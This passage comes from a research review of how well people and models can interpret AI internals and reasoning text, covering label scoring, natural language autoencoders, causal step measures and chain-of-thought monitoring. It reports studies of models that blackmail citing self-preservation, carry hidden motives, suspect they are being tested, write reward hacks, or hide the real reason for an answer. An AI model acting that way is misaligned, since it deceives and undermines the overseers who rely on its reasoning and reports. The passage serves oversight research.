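Paulo and colleagues had people rate, from 1 to 4, how well 81 labels described texts. These ratings agreed moderately with the scoring model's results, with rank correlations of 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. But the model had to use each label to recognise activating texts, a different task from rating how well it fitted.

The intruder test gave people and models the same task. Across 56 features of a small language model, people found the intruder 65% of the time, a score of 0.56 after correcting for guessing. They did better (78%) on texts that activated the feature most strongly. The rank correlation between people's accuracy and that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet across features was 0.85, and people mostly did better than the model. But the people were Paulo and Belrose, who had designed the test. Because the test has no label,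 it shows only that readers could see what the texts had in common, not that they would have understood a written description of it.

*C²R* (2026), which proposes a way of training better SAEs, recruited three people at a university to predict activations from labels for 30 features. GPT-5-mini agreed with them on 97.3% of predictions, but the label scores calculated from those predictions had a correlation of only 0.74. This can happen if most of the texts are easy, since a person and a model may agree on all of those and still disagree about which features have good labels. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two experienced researchers rated how plausible the descriptions of 40 features were. An automatic score gave the same pass-or-fail result as one researcher for 38 features and as the other for 37. This supports using the score in place of expert ratings of plausibility, but the researchers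 didn't have to predict what the features would do.

The scores also may not measure anything stable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored the same features repeatedly, changing one choice each time, such as the collection of texts, the random selection of activating texts, the labelling model or the wording of the label. Together, these choices affected scores more than the design of the SAE did.

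Detection was the steadiest of the four methods they tested, but it was still unreliable. Their reliability measure is 1 if differences between features account for all the variation in scores, and they call anything below 0.5 poor. When they changed only which activating texts were used, detection's reliability was 0.18 on one language model and 0.07 on another. The ten features with the best detection scores with one selection of texts overlapped with the top ten from another about as much as chance would predict. Averages over many features were fairly steady, which helps a researcher describe a whole SAE but doesn't help an overseer judge a particular label.

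Fuzzing was unreliable under every change tested. Rewording the label reduced its reliability to 0.24 and 0.27 on the two models, compared with 0.82 and 0.93 for detection. Yet fuzzing had agreed best with people's ratings in Paulo and colleagues' study, so agreement with people in one set-up may not hold in another.

Chen (2026) found in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* that a simple rule can pass one fuzzing test without reading the label. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features, stores tests in which most of the activating texts are trimmed to put the word with the strongest activation in the middle. Chen's rule ignores the label and answers yes whenever the middle word is marked. On tests for 500 features of GPT-2 small, an early language model, the rule scored 0.979, while the language models that had taken the test scored 0.838. Guessing would have scored 0.5.

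The website doesn't store which words were marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the program's code. The rule's score fell to 0.880 when the marks in non-activating texts were placed at random instead. But another rule, which only counts the marks and so doesn't depend on their positions, scored 0.969.

These results don't show that the language models used the middle-word rule. When the rule gave the wrong answer, the models rarely followed it, though there were only 16 such cases for each model. Chen also tested the labels on texts cut at random places, which removes the clue. On these texts, a commercial model's predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the real activations when it was given the right labels, and 0.013 when the labels were shuffled. The labels did contain information, but the stored fuzzing scores couldn't prove it. Chen recommends reporting each score alongside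 the best result possible without the explanation. Zimmermann and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2021 by testing people who saw no example images.

### Turning internal activity into text

A label describes one feature, but many features are active at once. Newer tools describe their combined activity in ordinary language. In December 2025, Anthropic introduced Activation Oracles, language models that learn to answer questions about their own activations. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues published *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

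A natural language autoencoder uses two modified copies of the model it explains:

1. One copy, the verbalizer, receives the list of numbers that represents the model's internal activity at one point in a text, and writes a description of it.
2. The other copy, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the numbers.
3. Training rewards both copies when the recovered numbers are close to the originals.

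The verbalizer and reconstructor learn together, like the speaker and listener that Teneggi and colleagues trained to describe birds, and they could develop a private code in the same way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being understandable or faithful, but they found that the descriptions became more informative during training on three Claude models. For example, the descriptions could reveal a user's occupation when the model could infer it from the conversation.

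The descriptions can also be wrong. Anthropic's announcement *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives an example in which a description quoted words about a white jacket, but the text didn't contain those words. A reader can catch that mistake by checking the text, but a false statement about the model's reasoning is much harder to check. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for themes that recur across descriptions instead of relying on single statements, and try to confirm what they find by other methods.

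In an evaluation of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files, 16% of the verbalizer's descriptions showed signs that Claude suspected a test, though Claude never expressed this in writing. The figure was under 1% in ordinary conversations from users who had agreed to share them. This difference makes it unlikely that the verbalizer invented the suspicion at random. But the verbalizer is a copy of a language model, so it might have recognised the artificial situation from the activity it was describing and added the suspicion itself.

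A more demanding test used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic had trained to have a hidden motive. The motive led to dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe, and AI agents acting as auditors had to find the single motive behind them. Auditors with access to the descriptions succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without seeing the training data that had created the motive, compared with under 3% for auditors with other tools. We don't know how well people would have done.

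Demand for these tools is growing because models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity. Natural language autoencoders take too much compute for much of that work because they write hundreds of tokens for every point in a text that they describe. Anthropic considers this impractical for covering all of a long transcript or for large-scale monitoring during training.

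Anthropic's researchers read these descriptions when they check new models before release, so they count as overseers. But the announcement describes no experiment that measured how accurately people interpret the descriptions. A forced-choice test would be simple to set up with models whose hidden motives are known. People could read descriptions of one model's activity and choose its motive from four options, while a control group read descriptions of a different model's activity.

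## Telling which reasoning steps shaped the answer

Reasoning text looks easier to interpret than a heatmap or a list of activations because it consists of ordinary sentences and seems to show the model working towards its answer. An overseer who wants to know what decided the answer will probably look for the sentence that did. To measure how often people find that sentence, researchers need an independent way to identify it. They have several, and a sentence can count as a cause by one method but not by another.

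### Measuring a step's influence

The removal test, which Levy and colleagues used for the sprint question, measures the influence of one sentence on a later one. Let q be the problem, s₁, s₂ and so on the sentences, and M(…) the next sentence the model writes after a given text. Sentence c is a cause of the target sentence t if

M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁) ≉ M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁ without s_c)

where ≉ means "differs in meaning from". The researchers made the model choose its most probable continuation every time, so random variation couldn't cause a difference. Another language model rated how similar the two versions of the target were. A rating of 2 or lower out of 10 counted as a change and 8 or higher as no change, and the researchers left out everything in between. They never deleted the sentence just before the target, because the model would simply write it again.

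This test doesn't measure effects on the model's answer. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured these by making a model finish the same solution many times. It restarts 100 times from just before a sentence, which it then has to write afresh, and 100 times from just after it. Let p₀(a) be the share of runs that end in answer a when the model rewrites the sentence, and p₁(a) the share when the original sentence stays. The resampling importance of the sentence is

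Σ p₀(a) × log(p₀(a) / p₁(a))

summed over all answers. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, and it is 0 when they are the same. Suppose the model answers 19 in half the runs and 20 in the other half when it rewrites the sentence, but answers 19 in 90% of runs when the sentence stays. The importance is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51.

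If the model rewrites the sentence in almost the same words, the comparison reveals little. Bogdan and colleagues therefore prefer a version called counterfactual importance, which uses only runs where the new sentence differs in meaning from the old one.

One problem in the study asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that the answer was 20, because each of the five base-16 digits takes four binary digits. The right answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and the leading zero doesn't count. The model's chance of finishing with the right answer fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12 of its reasoning, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model set out to convert the number to decimal and then to binary. An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately, misses the role of sentence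 13 because the model hasn't done the conversion yet.

Across 20 solutions to 10 hard problems, sentences that made plans or expressed doubt had higher counterfactual importance than sentences that calculated or recalled facts. Calculations ranked highest under the older method. A reader who looks for the decisive calculation may therefore focus on the wrong kind of sentence, though these results come mainly from one 14-billion-parameter model.

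Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, use a measure from reinforcement learning called advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the probability that the model reaches a chosen outcome from the text so far, s, and Q(s, a) is the same probability after adding step a. The outcome can be the correct answer or the model's original answer. Du and colleagues mostly use the original answer, because they want to explain what the model did.

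In one geometry solution, the model wrote two sentences that look equally important, each questioning whether it had made an error. The first was about the problem setup and didn't change the model's chance of reaching its eventual answer. The second was about the coordinates of point A, where the model found a wrong sign. This step raised the chance from about 52% to 94%, an advantage of 0.42.

Advantage also shows whether a sentence made an answer more or less likely. In the example with answers 19 and 20, a sentence that cut the share of 19s from 50% to 10% would have the same resampling importance, 0.51, as one that raised it from 50% to 90%. Their advantages for the answer 19 would be −0.4 and +0.4.

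A step can have zero advantage even if the argument depends on it. Du and colleagues describe a model that evaluates logical expressions so reliably that it gets the right answer from any point in its working. To evaluate "(true and false) or false", for example, the model has to establish that "true and false" is false, since otherwise the whole expression would be true. But if the model was certain to get this right, its chance of success was 1 both before and after the step, so the advantage is 0. Du and colleagues don't consider this a flaw, because the step didn't change the answer the model was going to reach.

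We could instead compare the step with whatever else the model might have written in its place. Du and colleagues prove that this comparison gives

A / (1 − π)

where π is the probability that the model writes this particular step. If the model writes the right value 98% of the time and fails otherwise, V is 0.98 and Q is 1. The advantage is only 0.02, but the comparison with the alternatives gives 0.02 / 0.02, or 1, the highest possible value. An overseer who wants to know when the model solved the problem needs the advantage, while one who wants to know whether the solution would survive a mistake at this step needs the other figure. Du and colleagues didn't test the second measure in practice because it is hard to decide when two differently worded steps count as different.

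### Eighty readers and fifty questions

Levy and colleagues made 50 questions like the one about sprints, where the right choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." They based the questions on solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B to 15 grade-school maths problems. Each question offered four sentences and a hint, and all 80 participants answered every question.

Participants chose correctly 29.0% of the time, with individual scores ranging from 12% to 48%. The table gives each result with the correction for guessing.

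| Answers counted | Correct | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| All | 29.0% | 0.05 |
| Questions from DeepSeek-R1 | 37.8% | 0.17 |
| Questions from Qwen3 | 20.9% | −0.05 |
| Most popular choice on each question | 40% | 0.20 |

Participants' backgrounds made no significant difference to their accuracy. Those with a background in science, technology, engineering or maths got 28% of questions right, and the others got 30%. Those who already knew about reasoning text got 29%, and those who didn't got 30%. Participants took 52 seconds per question on average, and taking longer didn't help. Over the test, they sped up from about 81 seconds per question to 43, without a significant change in accuracy.

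People often agreed with each other, however. On half the questions, at least 50% of the participants chose the same option, which would almost never happen if they were guessing. Those shared choices were right 40% of the time. (The abstract gives 42%, which is impossible for 25 questions, since 10 right answers make 40% and 11 make 44%.) Levy and colleagues' term for this consensus, a "shared illusion", seems too strong, because 40% is better than guessing and better than the average participant did alone. But because people agree so often, an overseer who asks a colleague for a second opinion will often hear the same wrong answer.

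Most people were right on a question about a dance class of 20 students. The target is "Let me calculate 25% of 16", and the cause is the sentence that supplies the number by working out that 16 students remain. In a question about sheep in three cities, the target multiplies Seattle's 20 sheep by four to get Charleston's. The cause is "Seattle has 20 sheep." At least half the participants instead chose a sentence saying that Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle. That was a sensible choice, but deleting the sentence changed nothing because the model had repeated the fact just before the target. Noticing the repetition could have helped someone rule out this sentence, but not identify the cause, since the text also mentions Seattle's 20 sheep twice.

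People scored 20.9% on Qwen3's text, which is worse than picking at random. They must have been drawn to the wrong sentences, even though the researchers hadn't chosen the distractors to mislead. It's less clear that Qwen3's reasoning is harder to follow than DeepSeek-R1's in general. The statistical tests allowed for differences between participants but not between questions, and there were only about 25 questions per model, so a different set of questions could have narrowed the gap.

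### Does the low score mean people misread the reasoning?

The removal test counts some causes that an overseer would have little reason to care about. In a question about buying 16 glasses, with every second one discounted, DeepSeek-R1 had already reached the correct total of $64 when it wrote the target sentence, "Wait, is that right?" Under the test, the cause is the opening sentence, "Okay, let's see," because without it the model would have stated the total instead of questioning it. At least half the participants chose the sentence that calculates the discounted price. They were wrong about what prompted the double-check, but the $64 does depend on the sentence they chose. Deleting "Okay, let's see" would probably not have changed the answer.

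Some of the changes that the removal test detects are small. In another question about the dance class, the target "So, 16 divided by 4 is 4" became a sentence beginning "So, 25% of 16 is 0.25". The model was about to calculate the same quantity by another route. The test can also turn a tiny effect into a change of sentence, because the model always writes whatever is most probable. Suppose it is 51% likely to begin the next sentence one way and 49% likely to begin it another. Deleting a sentence that shifts these figures by two points would produce a different target, so the test counts the deleted sentence as a cause.

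Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, avoid the second problem by measuring influence on a scale. They also delete sentences one at a time, but they keep the original target and measure how much less probable it becomes. In the simplest version, a sentence's influence is the average log probability of the target's tokens with the sentence in place, minus the average with it deleted. A question based on this measure could ask people to pick the sentence with the largest influence, so weak causes would no longer count as much as strong ones.

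The problems were also very easy for the models, which solved all 15. Levy and colleagues chose them so that participants could concentrate on the reasoning instead of the maths, but easy problems often have no decisive step. Du and colleagues called a step consequential if it very probably changed the chance of the model's eventual answer by more than 10 percentage points. Nearly all solutions to problems from the AIME, a difficult high-school competition, had at least one such step. Solutions to problems from GSM8K, the collection Levy and colleagues used, were less likely to have one. We can't predict from this how people would do on hard problems. The decisive step might stand out more, as the discovery of a wrong sign does, but readers would have to search much longer texts. The thinking model Du and colleagues studied wrote hundreds of steps on AIME problems, whereas no target in the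 human test came later than the twentieth sentence.

Each question had one target and one right answer. According to Levy and colleagues, this made the test easier, because finding one cause among four sentences is simpler than working out every connection in a text. The hints also made it easier. In a question about vacuum cleaners, the hint shows the model restating the information in the deleted sentence, which makes the answer fairly obvious, and most people got it right. However, an overseer seldom needs to know every connection between sentences. She may want only the main line of the argument, and nobody measured how well the participants understood that.

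A more basic difficulty is that deleting a sentence leaves a text the model would probably never have written. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of changing a model's reasoning in scenarios where it might blackmail somebody or expose private information. Sentences that the researchers wrote or copied from other reasoning texts usually had little effect on the model's decision, and the model often ignored or overrode them. Sentences with the intended meaning that the model itself produced at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the behaviour.

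Even careful experiments on the same text can give different results about which sentences influenced which others. Bogdan and colleagues measured this influence both by resampling and by blocking the model's attention to a sentence to see how its later predictions changed. The two sets of results had an average rank correlation of only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. The researchers consider this substantial, since resampling also captures indirect effects and contains random noise. But even perfect knowledge of one set of results would be only a weak guide to the other. The 29% is a low score against one particular measure of influence, and people might do better or worse against another.

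### Can language models find the important steps?

Du and colleagues studied how each step affected the final answer, which is closer to what an overseer would want to know. They had language models, not people, try to identify the steps that mattered. The reasoning came from small Qwen3 models working on six collections of maths problems, and the researchers estimated each step's value from 50 restarts.

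Each judge model received the problem, the correct answer, the whole solution and one step, and rated that step's advantage from −1 to 1. In the main comparison, only about 2% of steps were consequential, so a judge that called every step unimportant would have been right about 98% of the time. Du and colleagues therefore measured how well the ratings ranked the steps. Their score averages precision (the share of flagged steps that are consequential) as the judge flags more steps. Random ratings score about 0.02.

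Even a perfect judge couldn't score 1, because 50 restarts give only an estimate of each step's effect. The researchers estimated the highest realistic score, which they call the noise ceiling, by using half of the restarts to predict the labels from the other half. These predictions scored about 0.6. The best untrained judge, Qwen3.6-27B, scored 0.065 on one set of problems and 0.080 on another, which is better than chance but far below the noise ceiling.

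Du and colleagues trained models, which they call critics, on examples labelled with the measured values. Training helped much more on solutions that ended in a wrong answer, where the critics scored 0.28 to 0.30, about half the ceiling. On solutions that ended in the right answer, they scored only 0.065 to 0.10, though the ceiling was about as high. When the critics flagged just the top 0.5% of steps, 55% to 60% of the flagged steps in wrong solutions were consequential, compared with 8% to 16% in right ones.

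Critics may do well on wrong answers partly because the consequential step in those solutions was often the one that stated the final answer, which a critic can recognise without understanding the reasoning. Mistakes may also be easier to spot than good ideas. In either case, a trained reader seems to learn useful information from the text about what went wrong in a failed solution, but much less about how the model reached a correct one.

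Today's best models may do better than the ones tested here. The untrained judges improved with size, from 0.021 for the smallest to 0.065 for Qwen3.6-27B, and much stronger models exist. But the trained critics hardly improved with size, which suggests that some of the information isn't in the text.

In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) found more direct evidence of this. They looked for a small set of steps from which a model could still reach the right answer in at least four of five attempts. The set had to be text the model could plausibly have written, which ruled out stating the answer. They counted steps in the set as important and steps the search had discarded early as removable. The sets usually contained only a fifth to a third of the steps needed to reach the answer.

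Gemini 2.5 Pro then read individual steps and judged whether each was important or removable. It was right at most 60% of the time (guessing would give 50%), even when it could see the preceding reasoning. A small classifier trained on the reasoning model's internal activations was right at least 80% of the time. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect accuracy, Gemini scored at most 0.20 and the classifier at least 0.60. The classifier used only activations up to and including the step, so they held information about the step's importance before the model had written anything that depended on it.

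The comparison somewhat favours the classifier because it had training examples, unlike Gemini, and because Nikankin and colleagues had used the model's internal signals to find the important steps. They repeated the analysis with other labels as a check. Classifiers trained on the text alone did better than Gemini but worse than the one trained on the model's activity, so Gemini's lack of training examples explains only part of the gap.

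Gemini also did badly at choosing which steps to remove. Removing steps in the order it suggested left larger sets than removing them in random order, for all five models and both collections of problems.

Internal classifiers could be practical for overseers because they take little compute to run. *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* also reports that a sentence's importance can be reliably predicted from a model's internal activity, and notes that resampling takes hundreds of runs per prompt. Such a tool could highlight the sentences that mattered, but the overseer would still have to interpret them. The highlighting would be a kind of heatmap over the reasoning text, and researchers would need to test whether people understood it.

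### How much work the written steps do

If the model ignored its reasoning text, there would be no important step to identify. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) tested whether the model uses that text, using chains of facts about invented words in the form "The r of X is Y". To answer a question, the model had to follow two to six links and write down the result of each.

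For each step, the researchers made a second version of the problem in which that step led to a different word, and so to a different final answer. They ran the model on this version, saved its internal activity at the point where it wrote the new word, and inserted that activity at the same step of the original run. They then checked whether the answer changed to the one they had predicted. This is a strict test because merely disrupting the model would rarely produce that answer.

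With Qwen3-4B, the answer changed as predicted for 76.9% of steps, compared with 11.3% when the researchers inserted the activity at a random place. Making the same change to the underlying fact in the problem succeeded 83% of the time, so some of the failures probably come from the method rather than from steps the model didn't use. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B relied less on its steps, and its rate fell from 68% with two links to 30% with six.

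Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane also tried changing the word in the written text. This changed Qwen3-4B's answer 88.2% of the time, and they conclude that text editing overstates how much the model relies on its steps. But the two methods test different things, since a model can see an edited word and adjust to it. Both results show that the text can affect the answer in a task that practically requires it. The task was artificial, and its steps were short and explicit, unlike the rambling text in the questions about James and his sprints.

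On more natural problems, much of the reasoning comes too late to affect the answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut off three models' reasoning after each sentence and made them answer immediately. They kept only the problems on which reasoning made the model much more confident. Confidence typically jumped at a single sentence. In gpt-oss-20b's solutions to one set of maths problems, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The largest jump came 13% to 23% of the way through the text for one of Google's Gemma models and 43% to 68% of the way through for gpt-oss-20b.

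After that point, the models often kept expressing doubt and rechecking, but their answer hardly ever changed. gpt-oss-20b kept its answer in 95% of runs when the researchers altered a fifth of the numbers after the jump, but in only 61% when they altered a fifth of the numbers before it and ended the text at the jump. So a late "wait" may look like reconsideration even though the answer is already settled. Still, readers can't always safely ignore the later text, since altering half of its numbers changed the answer in 28% of runs.

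*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* also makes the model answer early to measure the effect of changing the numbers in a step. Early answering has the weakness that Bogdan and colleagues found in the base-16 problem. It shows when the model becomes able to state the answer, which may be long after the sentence that put it on the right path. This may be why the studies disagree about how suddenly the model decides. When Du and colleagues restarted a thinking model instead of interrupting it, they found that it reached wrong answers gradually in 59% of cases and through a sudden jump in 24%. The studies also used different models and problems, which could explain some of the disagreement. If the change is gradual, there is no single right answer to which step decided the result, but a multiple-choice test would still force readers to pick one.

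Du and colleagues also report that in 61% of the thinking model's responses, the model was more likely than not to get the right answer from the first step onwards. They describe these problems as effectively solved before the response begins. Like the model that evaluates logical expressions, this model would usually have reached the right answer through one line of reasoning or another. The figure doesn't show that it could have answered without reasoning, because it could write new reasoning after every restart.

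### Reading the text for what it says

Levy and colleagues conclude that people should treat reasoning text as an artefact to investigate and not take it at face value. The best case for reading it anyway is in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from many AI companies and safety organisations. They want automated monitors to read reasoning text and flag signs that a model intends to misbehave, so that developers can block the action or look into it. Models that exploit a flaw in their training or obey a malicious web page have often written this openly in their reasoning, with phrases such as "Let's hack", which a reader can understand without knowing which sentence caused which.

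Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect a model's written reasoning to contain evidence of what shaped its answer. The first is that the model may need to write out its reasoning on hard tasks. In the Transformer design that nearly all leading models use, information can pass from later layers back to earlier ones only through the words the model writes, so a long enough chain of reasoning has to go through the text. The second is that models may still tend to write down what they are considering on easier tasks, even when they don't need to. Korbak and colleagues consider this second reason less dependable. They also accept that the text is incomplete, but argue that it can still be useful as one safeguard among several.

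The low score on the removal test doesn't refute this argument, because someone who can't tell whether "Okay, let's see" prompted a double-check may still recognise a plan to deceive a customer. But overseers who read the text for its content can easily mistake recognising the plan for knowing why the model adopted it.

In blackmail experiments by Macar and colleagues, four models wrote reasoning that led to blackmail, which sometimes included statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". A reader would naturally take these as the motive. To test whether they were, the researchers had the models rewrite the text from each sentence onwards, repeating this if the same idea came back. They counted how many attempts it took to remove an idea and measured how the model's decision changed once it was gone.

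Statements about survival took only one to four attempts to remove, fewer than any other kind of sentence, and removing them had almost no effect on the decision. Removing sentences that planned the blackmail, such as one proposing an email that made it clear a man's affair would be exposed, had more effect. An overseer who stopped the model because of that sentence would have been right to do so, and would have identified a step that influenced the decision. But if she then reported that the model acted because it wrote that its survival was more important than ethics, she would be citing a sentence that had hardly any influence.

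Macar and colleagues suggest that the declarations were rationalisations, and they question whether self-preservation drove the blackmail at all. Their experiment shows only that the written declarations had little effect on the decision. Even with every sentence about survival removed, the prompt still contains the threat to the model, which could affect the decision without the model mentioning it.

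Reading for content can also succeed when there is no important step to find. Du and colleagues gave a small model 100 online posts whose writers the online community had clearly condemned, and asked whether each writer had behaved badly. Adding a remark that an expert thought the writer was not in the wrong raised the share of answers in the writer's favour from 37% to 95%. It also reduced the share of responses with any consequential step from 58% to 15%, because the remark usually settled the answer before the reasoning began. In one response, the model wrote that the expert thought the writer was not in the wrong, so the answer would be B. That sentence had almost no effect by the advantage measure, but someone reading it would have learned the real reason for the answer.

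Such a reader depends on the reason appearing in the text, and it may not. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues added a remark to a prompt that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer, and collected reasoning that reached this answer without mentioning the professor. They then copied the beginning of the reasoning into a prompt without the remark and let the model continue. The more they copied, the more often the model gave the professor's answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The remark had biased many small choices, including whether to reconsider. The word "wait" appeared 30% less often in reasoning written with the remark. An overseer reading one such text would find no sentence to object to, and knowing which step mattered most wouldn't help her.

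Korbak and colleagues warn that harmless-looking text is weak evidence of safety when the model doesn't need the text for the task, because the model might reason about something harmful internally and write only innocent sentences. They also think training could make the text less readable, especially if developers reward models for reasoning that looks good. They add that models will need to write out their reasoning for fewer tasks as they become able to do more complex reasoning internally.

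Developers who rely on content therefore need to check that it remains readable. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes two scores, which a language model assigns using a fixed prompt. Legibility is whether a person could follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the text contains what a person would need to reach the same answer. Neither score requires knowing which steps the model used, so they avoid the extra computation of resampling. But a text could score highly on both and still give a sound argument that the model did not use. As with the other listener models, a language model may also rate a text as clear when people can't follow it, so the scores would need to be checked against how well people follow the same reasoning.

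## Finding the faulty step in a chain of reasoning

Overseers also read reasoning text to check whether it is correct. People do much better at this than at working out which sentence influenced the model, because they can check each line against the problem without knowing anything about the model.

One grade-school problem asks for the area in square feet of a bathroom floor that is ten 6-inch tiles wide and twenty 6-inch tiles long. Suppose a model writes:

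1. The width is 10 × 6 = 60 inches and the length is 20 × 6 = 120 inches.
2. 60 inches is 6 feet.
3. 120 inches is 10 feet.
4. The area is 6 × 10 = 60 square feet.

Anyone who knows that a foot has 12 inches can see that step 2 is wrong. Step 4 also gives the wrong area, but only because it uses the result of step 2. The faulty step is the first one that doesn't follow from the problem and the steps before it.

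A faulty step may not have influenced the answer. The model could write the faulty step 2 and still give the correct answer, 50 square feet, if it had already worked out the area internally.

Researchers score the search for a faulty step with two measures:

localization accuracy = faulty solutions where the reader marks the faulty step / faulty solutions where the reader marks any step

false-alarm rate = correct solutions that the reader flags as faulty / all correct solutions

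Localization accuracy is identification accuracy with the faulty step as the target and the other steps as distractors. Suppose a reader sees 20 faulty solutions and 20 correct ones. She marks a step in 16 of the faulty solutions, picks the right step in 12 of those, and flags 5 of the correct solutions as faulty. Her localization accuracy is 12/16, or 75%, and her false-alarm rate is 5/20, or 25%. Localization accuracy excludes the four faulty solutions in which she marked nothing, but an overseer would care about those too. She found the faulty step in 12 of all 20 faulty solutions, or 60%.

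### Six formats for the same problem

Lim and colleagues, who planted errors in GPT-5's solutions, wanted to know which format of reasoning makes errors easiest to find. They had GPT-5 solve each problem in six ways:

- a direct answer, with no request for reasoning
- plain step-by-step text, prompted by "Let's think step by step"
- several separate solutions, with a vote on the answer
- a plan, followed by a solution that carries it out
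- least-to-most decomposition, which splits the problem into smaller questions and answers them in order
- a general template from earlier problems, applied to the new one

The problems covered grade-school maths, logic puzzles and questions that require combining facts from several passages. The researchers kept only the 27 of 140 candidate problems that GPT-5 solved correctly in all six formats, which probably favoured easy ones.

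The 50 participants were students recruited from courses the principal investigator taught. Each worked on three problems, one of which tested whether they could find an error. They saw that problem in all six formats, some with a planted error and some without. For each version, they could pick a step, say there was no error, or say they couldn't tell where the error was.

The last column below is calculated from the researchers' counts and includes the faulty solutions in which a reader marked no step.

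| Format | Votes for most helpful | False alarms | Localization accuracy | Faulty step found, all faulty solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 3 | 12.5% (3/24) | 60.0% (15/25) | 58% |
| Plain step-by-step | 11 | 7.7% (2/26) | 95.5% (21/22) | 88% |
| Several solutions | 0 | 12.5% (13/104) | 73.2% (30/41) | 65% |
| Plan, then solve | 13 | 19.2% (5/26) | 57.1% (12/21) | 50% |
| Least-to-most | 11 | 20.8% (5/24) | 90.5% (19/21) | 73% |
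| Template | 7 | 17.4% (4/23) | 52.2% (12/23) | 44% |

In every format, readers flagged between 92% and 96% of the faulty solutions, but they located the faulty step much more reliably in some formats than in others. The solutions averaged 3.8 steps, so a random guess would be right about 26% of the time. After correcting for guessing, accuracy at locating the faulty step was about 0.94 for plain text, 0.87 for least-to-most and 0.42 for plan-then-solve.

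Readers who found the faulty step didn't always understand the mistake. None of the 12 who found it in a plan-then-solve solution chose the right description of the error from a list, compared with 10 of the 21 who found it in a plain-text solution.

False alarms matter most when errors are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 solutions are faulty. At the rates in this experiment, readers of plain text would flag 92 faulty solutions and 69 correct ones, so 57% of their warnings would be justified. Readers of plan-then-solve text would flag 96 faulty solutions and 173 correct ones, so 36% would be justified.

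However, those false-alarm rates come from 2 of 26 responses and 5 of 26, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difference in localization accuracy, 21 of 22 against 12 of 21, is less likely to be. But it is based on very few texts, since the researchers made only 42 faulty solutions, six for each of these two formats. If a couple of the errors in the plan-then-solve solutions happened to be hard to locate, the format would look worse than it is.

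The comparison with least-to-most has another problem. The researchers planted factual errors only in the least-to-most and template formats, where they could change a fact without altering the source passages. Readers given the factual questions therefore saw only correct solutions in the other four formats. If factual errors are harder to locate than wrong calculations, this would lower the scores for least-to-most and template.

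The absolute scores may also overstate how well people would find errors in ordinary oversight. Each student saw the same problem six times, so a student who had already read a correct version could spot the error in a faulty one by comparing them. Showing the formats in random order spreads this advantage across the formats, but an overseer usually has only one solution to read. The solutions were also short, and each faulty one contained a single error.

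### Readers disagree about which step is key

On a separate problem, Lim and colleagues asked the students which step was most important for reaching the answer. They measured the students' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when people agree no more than by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Alpha ranged from 0.11 for the template format to 0.37 for several solutions, and was 0.30 for plain text.

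The question's wording may have contributed to the disagreement. Students had to choose the step that "most directly leads to" the answer or was most important for producing it, and these can be different steps. In the bathroom problem, step 4 leads most directly to the answer, but a reader could reasonably consider the calculation of the width and length more important. Unlike in the causal-step test, the researchers had no measured cause to compare the choices with, so even complete agreement wouldn't have shown that the students were right.

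### Do people prefer the formats that work?

Lim and colleagues conclude that people's preferences are a poor guide to which format helps them check an answer. The students most often chose plan-then-solve as the most helpful format overall, although its accuracy in locating the faulty step was among the lowest. But plan-then-solve beat plain text by only 13 votes to 11, which is weak evidence that students preferred it.

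More specific questions give a clearer picture:

| Question | Plain step-by-step | Plan, then solve | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which format made you most confident when deciding whether to trust the reasoning? | 4 | 16 | 15 |
| Which made it easiest to detect faulty steps? | 16 | 6 | 9 |
| Which made it easiest to see where the reasoning went wrong? | 10 | 5 | 13 |

The two formats students named most often for seeing where the reasoning went wrong, plain text and least-to-most, also had the highest localization accuracy, so the students seem to have had a fair idea of which formats helped them find errors. As a group, however, they were most confident with plan-then-solve, which few of them considered good for finding mistakes. A developer who asked users which format was most helpful, rather than which made errors easiest to find, might therefore choose plan-then-solve.

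Least-to-most, the format students named most often for locating errors, had the highest false-alarm rate, but that rate is based on five false alarms in 24 responses. The researchers emphasise this result, and it would be a concern if it held up, because people who raise a false alarm don't necessarily realise it.

When rating individual solutions, students said they would rely most on the plain text, giving it an average of 4.04 out of 5 compared with 3.88 for plan-then-solve. They also found it the easiest to understand. They seem to have valued plain text when reading a solution, but explicit structure when comparing formats afterwards.

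### The same steps in a different layout

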